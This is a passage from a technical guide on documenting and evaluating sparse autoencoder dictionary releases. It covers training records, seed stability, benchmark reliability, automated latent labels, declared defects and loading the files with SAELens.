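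The documentation should give the formula for the sparsity penalty as well as its weight. He et al. list a penalty weight of 1.0 "with a target L0", but the loss in their paper is the squared error plus the weight times L0, with no target. Under the printed loss, L0 depends on the size of the reconstruction error, whereas a target pulls L0 towards a chosen number. Anyone retraining the dictionaries would need the code to find out how the target enters the loss. He et al. promise to release the code and weights "in the coming months".

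### What published dictionaries come with

The table compares the records for three collections. A dash means the item is missing from the paper's training section, although a settings file elsewhere in the release may include it.

| | Gemma Scope | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data | in-house pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, 90% of Sample-10BT |
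| Tokens | 4, 8 or 16 billion, depending on width | – | – |
| Batch size | 4,096 | – | 20,480 |
| Optimizer | Adam, betas 0 and 0.999, epsilon 10⁻⁸ | – | Adam, betas 0 and 0.999, epsilon 10⁻⁸ |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Learning-rate warmup | 1,000 steps, cosine, from a tenth of the full rate | – | 1,000 steps, linear |
| Sparsity | L0 penalty, several strengths | TopK, k = 50 or 100 | L0 penalty, weight 1.0, with a target |
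| Sparsity warmup | 10,000 steps, linear | – | 2,000 steps |
| JumpReLU bandwidth | 0.001 | not applicable | 0.001 |
| Auxiliary loss | – | weight 1/32 | – |
| Seed | – | – | – |
| Code commit | – | – | – |

The bandwidth controls how the training code estimates gradients for the JumpReLU thresholds. Adam's first beta controls momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. PyTorch sets it to 0.9 by default, so someone who relied on the defaults would add momentum that neither Gemma Scope nor Qwen3-Instruct SAE used.

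Gemma Scope has the most complete record of the three, but its training text isn't public. Qwen3-Instruct SAE uses public text, but the paper's hyperparameter list omits the number of steps. A full pass over 9 billion training tokens would take about 439,000 steps, and a reader can't tell whether the run was shorter or longer. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* leaves out both the text and the token count, so an outsider couldn't even train a comparable dictionary on the same amount of other data.

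For smaller releases, a token count may be all that's easy to find. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* lists the training budgets stated by several Pythia releases. The budget is 8.2 billion tokens for EleutherAI's Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M dictionaries, and 2 billion for the ReLU dictionaries from Samuel Marks's group. For EleutherAI's dictionaries on the deduplicated Pythia-70M, the paper lists "none stated". These dictionaries cover the same model and layers as the ReLU ones, so researchers may want to use the two sets to compare TopK with ReLU. Without the missing budget, they can't tell how much of any difference comes from the amount of training.

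Public datasets can also leave part of the training text unspecified. The instruction-tuned Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries were trained on conversations in which Gemma models replied to public prompts. To rebuild these conversations, a reviewer would need the replies or at least the sampling settings, though the settings might not reproduce identical text on other hardware.

### Checking the numbers against each other

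Several entries in the record depend on each other, so a reviewer can catch mistakes with a calculator. Steps multiplied by batch size should give the number of activations seen. Suppose a settings file lists 120,000 steps of 16,384 activations and the card lists 2 billion tokens:

120,000 × 16,384 = 1,966,080,000

The result is within 2% of the stated total, so rounding can explain the difference. If the settings file listed a batch size of 8,192, the result would be 0.98 billion, and either the card or the file would be wrong.

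Exact counts allow a stricter check than rounded ones. Karl Li, who wrote the paper with the Pythia budgets, trained his own dictionaries on 199,999,488 activations. That number is a multiple of 16,384 but not of 32,768. A reader who found a batch size of 32,768 in the code would therefore know that something didn't match, which a rounded count of 200 million would not have revealed.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations with a batch size of 2,048. They write that they used each selected activation once and kept the number of optimization steps fixed across budgets. These statements can't both be true as written, because at that batch size one pass through 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps and one pass through 5 million takes about 2,441.

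The sparsity penalty warms up over 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,441 steps would end before the penalty reached half strength. The small runs don't seem to have ended that early. Among the ReLU dictionaries with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B, the strongest penalty gave an L0 of 83.4 with 5 million activations and 84.0 with 500 million, which would be surprising if the smaller run had used less than half the penalty. Perhaps the small runs reused activations or had a shorter warmup. Readers could tell which if the documentation listed activations kept, activations seen and steps separately.

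### How many activations a dictionary needs

The study by Ghosh and colleagues shows that a training budget can be large enough for one purpose and too small for another. They trained four types of dictionary (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK) on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using text from FineWeb. For the smaller budgets, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each buffer. They scored the dictionaries with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and compared each small-budget dictionary with the one trained on 500 million activations.

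Loss recovered, the first measure in the table below, compares three prediction losses: the model's own loss, its loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, and its loss when the activation is set to zero.

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − model's own loss)

The probing score is the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single latent. The description score measures how well a language model's description of a latent, written from examples, predicts where the latent activates on new text. The figures are for a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents and k = 80.

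| Activations | Loss recovered | Probing | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.815 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.833 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.835 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.821 |

Loss recovered rises with the training budget, but probing and description scores don't rise steadily, and the dictionary trained on the most data isn't the best on either. Ghosh and colleagues describe the gap in loss recovered as modest even for the dictionary trained on 5 million activations. The gap looks larger in terms of delta loss. That dictionary fails to recover 2.1% of the loss, compared with 1.3% for the one trained on the full data, so its delta loss is about 1.6 times as high. With 50 million activations, delta loss is about 1.15 times as high as with the full data.

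More data even worsened the score for absorption, which occurs when other latents take over part of a concept that ought to have its own latent. In a paired test on the ReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the full-budget dictionaries scored worse than those trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and the differences were statistically significant. For BatchTopK, the differences were in the same direction but weren't significant. That test had only four pairs of dictionaries, compared with 12 for ReLU, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

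The latents changed much more than the scores. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a small-budget dictionary with one in the full-budget dictionary, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities exceed 0.7. The table gives the percentage of shared latents.

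| Dictionary | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

Without the similarity requirement, the encoder and decoder pairings already agree for 67% of latents in the smallest Gemma BatchTopK dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that recognizable counterparts appear early, but counterparts can respond to very different text. In one of their own examples, latent 411 of a ReLU dictionary trained on 5 million activations responds to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner in the full-budget dictionary responds to mathematical expressions and code.

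The examples also suggest that the runs had the same initial weights. In two of the three pairs in the paper, both latents have the same index (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). Two dictionaries are unlikely to learn the same concept at the same index unless they started out alike. If they did, some of the agreement between pairings may come from the initial weights, since a latent that barely changed during training would still resemble its counterpart. The shared percentages may then overstate the overlap that an independent retraining would find. The comparison also lacks a pair of full-budget dictionaries with different seeds, which would show how much of the shortfall at 50 million activations comes from the smaller budget.

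A releaser should also record how they chose the activations. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, the activations from farthest-point sampling had norms 29% larger on average. For the BatchTopK dictionary in the first table, farthest-point sampling lowered loss recovered from 0.979 to 0.951 and L0 from 80 to 51. L0 may have fallen because the fixed threshold was set during training on unusually large activations, so fewer latents pass it on ordinary text. But description scores were higher with farthest-point sampling in 79% of the comparisons across models, dictionary types and budgets. Two dictionaries with "5 million activations" on their cards could therefore differ considerably because of how those activations were chosen.

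### Dictionaries trained with different seeds

Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed produces a different dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that runs differing only in seed shared about 30% of their latents. Dictionaries differ across seeds even without massive activations, which can worsen the disagreement for the latents that matter most to the model's loss.

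Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on the same 1 billion activations in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries. About 52% of latents were stable, which they define as reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

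The 75% and 30% figures measure different things. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions and let several latents share a partner, while Paulo and Belrose match latents one to one and require the encoders to match as well. Allowing shared partners made little difference in a check on the GPT-2 dictionaries. The encoder requirement probably matters more, and the models and dictionary widths also differ.

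The selection rule has a large effect on stability. These results are for the same layer and width:

| Rule | L0 | FVU | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.167 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

ReLU gives the most repeatable latents but the worst reconstruction. A releaser who chooses TopK for its low FVU therefore gets latents that are harder for others to reproduce. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that ReLU dictionaries had more shared latents than BatchTopK ones on every model.

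Stability also depends on the layer and the width, so one result can't describe a whole collection of dictionaries. With 16,384 latents, 22% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, 0.5% were unstable at layer 18. At layer 7 of the deduplicated Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6% with 16,384 latents to 47% with 65,536. The definition of stability can also affect the numbers. Another table in the paper gives 45% stable latents for GPT-2's layer 7 at the same width, instead of 52%, perhaps because the comparison used a different number of runs.

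When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. In the budget study, Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the full-data one as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible dictionary and that all the best dictionaries have the same directions, apart from their order. The remaining instability suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails for GPT-2.

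Unstable latents usually matter less. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents also activated less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Typical examples respond to words that start with "Tor" or "wr".

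The unstable latents still carry shared structure. Together, those from one run cover nearly the same directions as those from another, but each run divides the space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a synthetic test with 100 known features, 20 of them in a single plane, in a 32-dimensional space. Nearly every run recovered the other 80. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself far more than chance would predict. A concept can therefore be present in a retrained dictionary without having a latent of its own.

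A good automatic description doesn't show that a latent will reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, some latents still got high description scores. Few were stable across seeds, so training with a second seed would have exposed the problem.

Outsiders can't make this comparison for most public dictionaries. Li trained his own because, he writes, "no public release offers a second training seed". McDougall and colleagues list seed variants in their report on Gemma Scope 2, so Li's statement isn't true of all releases, but it may still hold for the TopK dictionaries on small Pythia models that his study needed. Releasing dictionaries trained with a few different seeds, even for one layer, would let outsiders estimate how repeatable a collection is. A releaser who has trained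 several can also publish how often each latent reappears across them, so that an auditor can look up the rate for the latent that a claim depends on.

The release should specify what its seeds control. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the data order fixed and changed the initial weights. Li did the same for six runs, then trained two more with the same initial weights and different data orders. "Trained with three seeds" could mean that the initial weights changed, the data order changed, or both did.

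Pooling several runs can also produce a more repeatable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. They then briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The record for a pooled dictionary has to cover every source run and the final training.

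### What retraining can confirm

A reviewer with a complete record can retrain the dictionary and check whether the recipe gives the published scores. In Li's eight runs, FVU ranged from 0.1090 to 0.1094 at one layer and from 0.155 to 0.156 at the next, so the retrained scores should be close to the published ones. If a retrained dictionary of this kind had an FVU of 0.13 on the same text, the reviewer should look for a missing or wrong entry in the record before attributing the difference to the seed. Two or three runs are enough to give a rough idea of the normal spread.

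A reviewer can't confirm from matching scores that the published weights came from the stated recipe, because other recipes can reach the same FVU. The strongest test would be a rerun that produces identical weights, which requires the same seeds, data order, software and usually hardware. If the releaser publishes the initial weights, the token numbers of the first few batches and the loss after each of the first hundred steps, a reviewer could rerun and compare just the start of training, a partial test that takes little compute. Later in training, small rounding differences may add up until the runs diverge.

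Retraining can also test whether a latent behind a safety claim reliably reappears. A single retrained dictionary isn't enough, because a latent that reappears in 75% of runs will be missing from one run in four. Two independent runs will both miss it only about 6% of the time. With five independent runs, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the reappearance rate is above 55% if all of them contain the latent, or below 45% if none of them does.

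If a latent fails to reappear, that doesn't by itself refute the claim. Its concept may be spread over several latents in the new dictionary, as in the synthetic test, or may have a latent whose score falls just below the TopK cutoff. When Li carried predictions about the effects of latents from one seed to another, much of the loss involved latents just below the cutoff. The reviewer should check whether several latents together, or the unselected scores, pick out the same texts. A negative result would count against the claim that the model has one direction for "deception", for example, but only a test of the published weights can show that the published latent does something else.

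## Reporting evaluation results and known defects

A reviewer who has loaded or retrained a dictionary needs published scores to check it against. A release should report L0, FVU, delta loss and the share of dead latents separately for each dictionary in a collection. It should also include a file for each dictionary listing every latent's firing frequency, which is the share of tokens on which the latent is active.

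### Scores for each dictionary

Scores for a whole collection are too coarse for checking a single dictionary. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* groups the dictionaries by L0 into "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) and "big" (90–150). A reviewer who measures an L0 of 45 on a "medium" dictionary can't tell whether it loaded correctly. If the developer had reported an L0 of 32 for that dictionary, a measurement of 45 would point to a mistake.

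One dictionary's scores are also weak evidence about its neighbours. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), dictionaries trained on Qwen3-8B with one recipe and no auxiliary loss had 61% dead latents at layer 9, 83% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. A recipe can also behave differently on another model. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), identical settings left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. If 70% of a dictionary's 32,000 latents are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts, so its stated width is misleading.

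A reviewer can check the reported L0 against the firing frequencies, because L0 is their sum. In the small dictionary from the first section, the first two latents each fire on two of the four tokens and the third fires on one. Their frequencies are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to the L0 of 1.25. If the reported L0 differs from the sum in a real release, the developer probably measured L0 and the frequencies on different tokens or with different selection rules.

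### The protocol behind the scores

McDougall and colleagues measured L0, FVU and delta loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with special tokens masked out. This protocol is a good model for other releases, but the text came from the distribution of Gemma 3's pretraining data, which outsiders don't have, and the evaluation section doesn't give the number format. For firing frequencies, they used 50,000 sequences of the same length.

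An evaluation record for the invented FineWeb-Edu run in the previous section could fill both gaps:

```
text:              HuggingFaceFW/fineweb-edu, <40-character commit hash>
documents:         sample-10BT, from number 1,000,000 (not used in training)
sequences:         2,048 of 1,024 tokens, packed with a separator token
left out:          first position of each sequence
tokens scored:     2,095,104
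precision:         model in bfloat16, dictionary in float32
L0:                64.0
FVU:               0.112, original scale, one mean for all tokens
delta loss:        0.071 (from 2.613 to 2.684)
at left-out token: model's own activation kept
dead latents:      394 of 16,384, no activation on 51,150,000 tokens
firing frequency:  frequencies.csv, same 51,150,000 tokens
```

The record includes the excluded positions and the context length because either can change FVU severalfold. For delta loss, it must also include how the excluded tokens are handled.

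As in training, the number of dead latents found in evaluation depends on how much text the developer used. If a latent has an independent one-in-10-million chance of firing on each token, it has an 81% chance of never firing in 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, but a 0.6% chance of never firing in 50,000 sequences of that length.

Some developers count a latent as dead if it fires very rarely. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a typical threshold of 10⁻⁴, but it is unclear whether this refers to firing frequency or activation size. If it refers to frequency, a latent that fires on one token in 20,000 counts as dead, even though it fires about 105 times in 2.1 million tokens. Rare latents may be the ones a safety auditor cares about, so developers should state which quantity their threshold applies to and in what unit.

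### What SAEBench measures

FVU and delta loss don't show whether latents correspond to concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put together eight measures that cover more of what users want from a dictionary:

| Measure | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well with the reconstruction in place |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can tell from a latent's description which texts activate it |
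| Sparse probing | One or a few latents are enough to predict a concept, such as a person's profession |
| Absorption | The main latent for a concept doesn't miss cases that other latents have taken over |
| RAVEL | Editing latents changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leaves its language alone |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents lowers accuracy on biology questions but not on other subjects |
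| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing latents for gender stops a biased classifier from using gender to predict profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and not the others |

A dictionary can score worse than another on reconstruction but better on other measures. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven architectures and found that Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly worse than others but separated concepts much better.

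### How reliable the SAEBench scores are

David Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, later tested the reliability of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He examined automated interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, along with sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. He didn't examine absorption or unlearning.

One researcher scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. Any spread in the scores is noise, since the dictionary doesn't change. If the standard deviation of the five scores is s, two dictionaries scored once each must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

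| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the previous section's budget study, the probing scores after 5 million and 500 million activations differed by 0.033. That is just under the threshold for sparse probing, so the difference could be noise. But the thresholds come from a single dictionary, and Chanin found that the noise can be about twice as large on one dictionary as on another.

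The next test followed dictionaries through training. On four dictionaries with very different designs, TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed and SCR scores with 500 removed got worse as training went on. Someone who relied on these scores would prefer an early checkpoint to the finished dictionary. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants: four reconstruction scores, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score. On single-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best for each training seed.

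For the last test, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on artificial activations built from known directions, so he could measure how well each dictionary had recovered them. Sparse probing ranked the dictionaries in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that the dictionaries had room to represent. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents, a perfect dictionary made from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test couldn't cover them.

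Chanin recommends reporting the reconstruction scores, both kinds of sparse probing, RAVEL's disentangle score and automated interpretability, and dropping SCR and TPP. But even the recommended scores show less than they seem to. He took a public Gemma Scope dictionary and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction, and he also made a version with random weights and the same L0:

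| Version | Sparse probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made the decoder useless without affecting probing or interpretability scores, because both depend only on which latents fire. A high probing score therefore supports the claim that a few latents are enough to predict the tested concepts, but not that the latents' directions are right or that adding a direction to the model would have the expected effect. The card should also include the score for random weights, because without it readers could mistake 0.744 for a modest success.

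The card also needs the benchmark's version and settings. Chanin's SCR score for the original dictionary was 0.287 with the two default datasets and 0.208 with only one of them. With default settings, his results were within 0.012 of the scores the SAEBench team had published for that dictionary, except for SCR with 500 latents. An outsider can therefore reproduce these scores if the settings are public.

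### Latents that match a concept but never fire

A latent's decoder direction can match a concept almost perfectly even if the latent never fires when the concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this in a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the latent with the closest decoder direction, then presented the feature on its own 500 times. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired, compared with 2 in a well-trained one. Bal calls such latents causally inert, because setting a latent to zero has no effect if it is already zero.

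The abstract presents the 17 of 22 as 77% of features that pass a standard recovery test (cosine similarity of at least 0.90), but the body of the paper doesn't support this. In dictionaries with the degraded settings, only 11% of features passed on average, and Bal names just one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal retrained both dictionaries with fully deterministic code, 18 features passed in the degraded dictionary, 3 of them with inert matched latents. All 22 passed in the well-trained dictionary, 2 of them with inert matched latents. These are single runs on a toy model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to real dictionaries.

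The two inert matches in the well-trained dictionary are still informative, because their cosine similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. Both occurred because the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the dictionary had learned one latent for the pair. Suppose the latent's encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0). The first feature, present as the activation (2, 0), gives a score of 2. The second, present as (−2, 0), gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The usual test ignores the sign of the cosine, so the latent counts as a perfect match for both features, but an auditor who used it to monitor the second feature would never detect that feature.

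The same latent can still be used for steering. When Bal forced the two latents to negative values, the output for the silent features rose 310 and 203 times as much as the average change in the other outputs. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a latent is a good monitor, and a card should list each kind of evidence separately:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
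| The direction is close to a known or estimated direction for the concept | The decoder contains the direction | Whether the latent ever fires for the concept |
| The latent fires on texts with the concept | It responds to those texts | Whether it also fires on other texts |
| Setting the latent to zero weakens the behaviour | The behaviour depends on the latent in those texts | Whether adding the direction produces the behaviour |
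| Adding the direction produces the behaviour | The direction can steer the model | Whether the latent is active when the behaviour occurs naturally |

The evidence in the first two rows is correlational, and the evidence in the last two is causal. OpenAI's evidence for its "toxic persona" latent includes both a rise in activation, which is correlational, and a steering experiment, which is causal. If an auditor flags a transcript only because a latent was active, that transcript is correlational evidence.

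Bal also tested a public GPT-2 dictionary on 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. With the cosine threshold lowered to 0.5, 7 concepts had a matching latent, and 1 of those 7 latents never fired. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often a matching latent never fires. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so a label based only on the closest direction would have been wrong for most of them.

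### Labels and how to recompute their scores

Dictionaries have too many latents for people to label by hand, so a language model, called the explainer, usually writes the labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes its prompt and describes a procedure that others could follow. The explainer gets ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't, with marks around every token where the activation is above zero. Another developer might mark only the strongest activations and get a narrower label. A release should therefore name the explainer and its version and include the prompt, the examples and the rule for choosing them.

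A second model, the scorer, then tests the label on new text. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes two common tests. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted tokens activate the latent.

To recompute a detection score, a reviewer runs the dictionary on held-out text, collects passages where the latent fires and others where it doesn't, and gives them to the scorer in random order with the latent's label. Gerasimov and colleagues define the score as the share of correct answers, so a scorer that is right on 17 of 20 passages gets 0.85. The documentation must also give the mix of passages, because if only 2 of the 20 activate the latent, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 0.90. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on active and inactive passages, would be 0.50.

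Even balanced accuracy can be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary. In 91% of the active examples, the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked got a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label, while the language models that did the scoring averaged 0.838.

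Neuronpedia stores the text, the activations and the scorer's answers, but not the marks, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from code whose version he could only infer. If the marks on inactive examples are in random positions, the rule scores 0.880, and its advantage over the models is no longer statistically significant. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, still scores 0.969.

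Chen found little sign that the models had used the middle-token shortcut, although only 16 examples per scorer could have revealed it. The stored scores may therefore reflect the labels, but they aren't enough to establish it. A simple control is to score each latent again with a label from another latent. Chen did this on ordinary passages cut at random positions, with a scorer predicting every token's activation. The correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with a wrong one.

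The release should also name the scorer. On the stored runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812. Chen also recomputed every score from the stored answers, and for 112 of the 1,001 runs the result differed from the score on the website. A reviewer can find such differences only if the release includes the individual answers.

### Defects to declare

Dense latents fire on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues penalized high firing frequencies when they trained Gemma Scope 2, and report that an aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Anyone who finds dense latents in a dictionary they are releasing can list the indices, so that auditors don't mistake their frequent firing for a finding.

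Dead latents are easy to report, and some developers have reported them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites a dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and a 16-million-latent dictionary that OpenAI trained on GPT-4, in which 7% were dead. A list of the dead latents is more useful than the percentage alone because it lets an auditor distinguish a latent that did not fire on suspicious text from one that never fires.

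Absorption is harder to notice. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that misses 5% of them. A "deception" latent with the same defect would miss some kinds of deception, so its failure to fire would be weak evidence that a transcript is honest. Google DeepMind used a version of Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2 partly because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption. But the evaluation section of the technical paper has no absorption score, so users don't know how much remains.

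Splitting is a related problem in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a wider dictionary. An auditor who monitors only one of the narrower latents will miss the cases that the others cover. If a release includes dictionaries of several widths, the developer can list the related latents for any concept that a safety claim depends on.

Developers can also fix defects before release and describe what went wrong. McDougall and colleagues first built their multi-layer dictionaries by joining latents from single-layer ones and found that many latents from different layers represented nearly the same concept. They changed the procedure to skip latents that were too similar to ones already chosen. Because they reported the problem, users know to check for remaining duplicates.

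In a collection that covers every layer, training may fail at some of them, and an average would hide the failures. In the Qwen3-8B example, the mean share of dead latents over the three layers is 74%, which doesn't show that layer 18 is the worst. The releaser should choose limits for FVU, delta loss and dead latents before looking at the results, and mark every dictionary that exceeds them. If the releaser omits a failed layer without explanation, outsiders would wonder whether a file was missing.

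Finally, the developer should declare which languages and formats the training text didn't cover. FineWeb-Edu is English web text, so the scores for the invented run don't apply to Chinese, Python code or chat transcripts. A few hundred sequences of each would be enough to measure FVU, L0 and delta loss separately. If the developer hasn't done this, an entry such as "not tested on chat transcripts" lets auditors know that when a latent doesn't activate on a transcript, the dictionary may be at fault.

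## Packaging the files so that they load the same way later

Most users load a dictionary by calling a library function that finds the weight file, reads its settings and builds the dictionary. If either the library or the releaser's files change, the same line of code can return a different dictionary or stop working.

### From a function call to a working dictionary

In SAELens, a user identifies a dictionary with two names. SAELens' *Usage Guide* uses these two for a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary:

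```python
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    sae_id="layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium",
    release="gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res")
```

The `release` is a collection, and the `sae_id` identifies one dictionary in it. SAELens looks up both in `pretrained_saes.yaml`, a registry file included with the library that lists each dictionary's Hugging Face repository and folder. For a collection outside the registry, the user can enter a repository name as the `release` and a folder path as the `sae_id`. SAELens can also load a folder from disk.

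SAELens needs a loader for the dictionary's file format. Its own format has two main files: `cfg.json` for the settings and `sae_weights.safetensors` for the arrays. The first Gemma Scope dictionaries came in NPZ files, NumPy's archive format, and other developers use other layouts. A conversion loader downloads files in these other formats, renames and rearranges the arrays, and translates the settings into SAELens's fields. Developers can write loaders for unsupported formats.

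The call returns an object with methods for encoding and decoding. Its W_enc has one row per coordinate and one column per latent, so it is the transpose of the matrix in the first section's equations. W_dec is also transposed, so each latent's direction is a row instead of a column.

### Settings that the source files leave out

A loader can work out some settings from the arrays, but it has to get the others from a config file or assume them.

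| Setting | SAELens field | Can the arrays reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input size and number of latents | `d_in`, `d_sae` | yes |
| Selection rule | `architecture`, with `k` for TopK | partly: a threshold array suggests JumpReLU, but k leaves no trace |
| Scaling of the input | `normalize_activations` | no |
| Whether to subtract the decoder bias first | `apply_b_dec_to_input` | no |
| Hook point | `hook_name` | no |
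| Context length | `context_size` | no |
| Whether to add a start token | `prepend_bos` | no |

When a loader fills in a missing value, readers can't tell it from one the releaser supplied. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page for one of the first Gemma Scope dictionaries, lists the dataset as `monology/pile-uncopyrighted`, a public text collection. That can't be the training dataset, because Lieberum and colleagues trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. The conversion code probably filled in the value.

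The same page lists the architecture as `jumprelu` and the activation function as `relu`. These entries may be compatible inside the library, where the architecture field could determine the thresholds. But someone who rebuilt the dictionary from the activation function alone would omit the thresholds and get false positives.

Whoever releases a dictionary should write every field into the config, even those that match the library's current default, and enter "unknown" where no record exists. Anyone who converts another developer's files should list the values they filled in themselves.

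### What version 6 of SAELens changed

Before version 6, SAELens' `from_pretrained` returned three values: the dictionary, a Python dict of settings, and a tensor recording how often each latent fires. According to SAELens' older documentation, the dict held the original settings from the Hugging Face repository, to make problems with old configs easier to debug. Version 6 returns only the dictionary. Version 6.0.0 came out on 14 July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* list of the library's releases.

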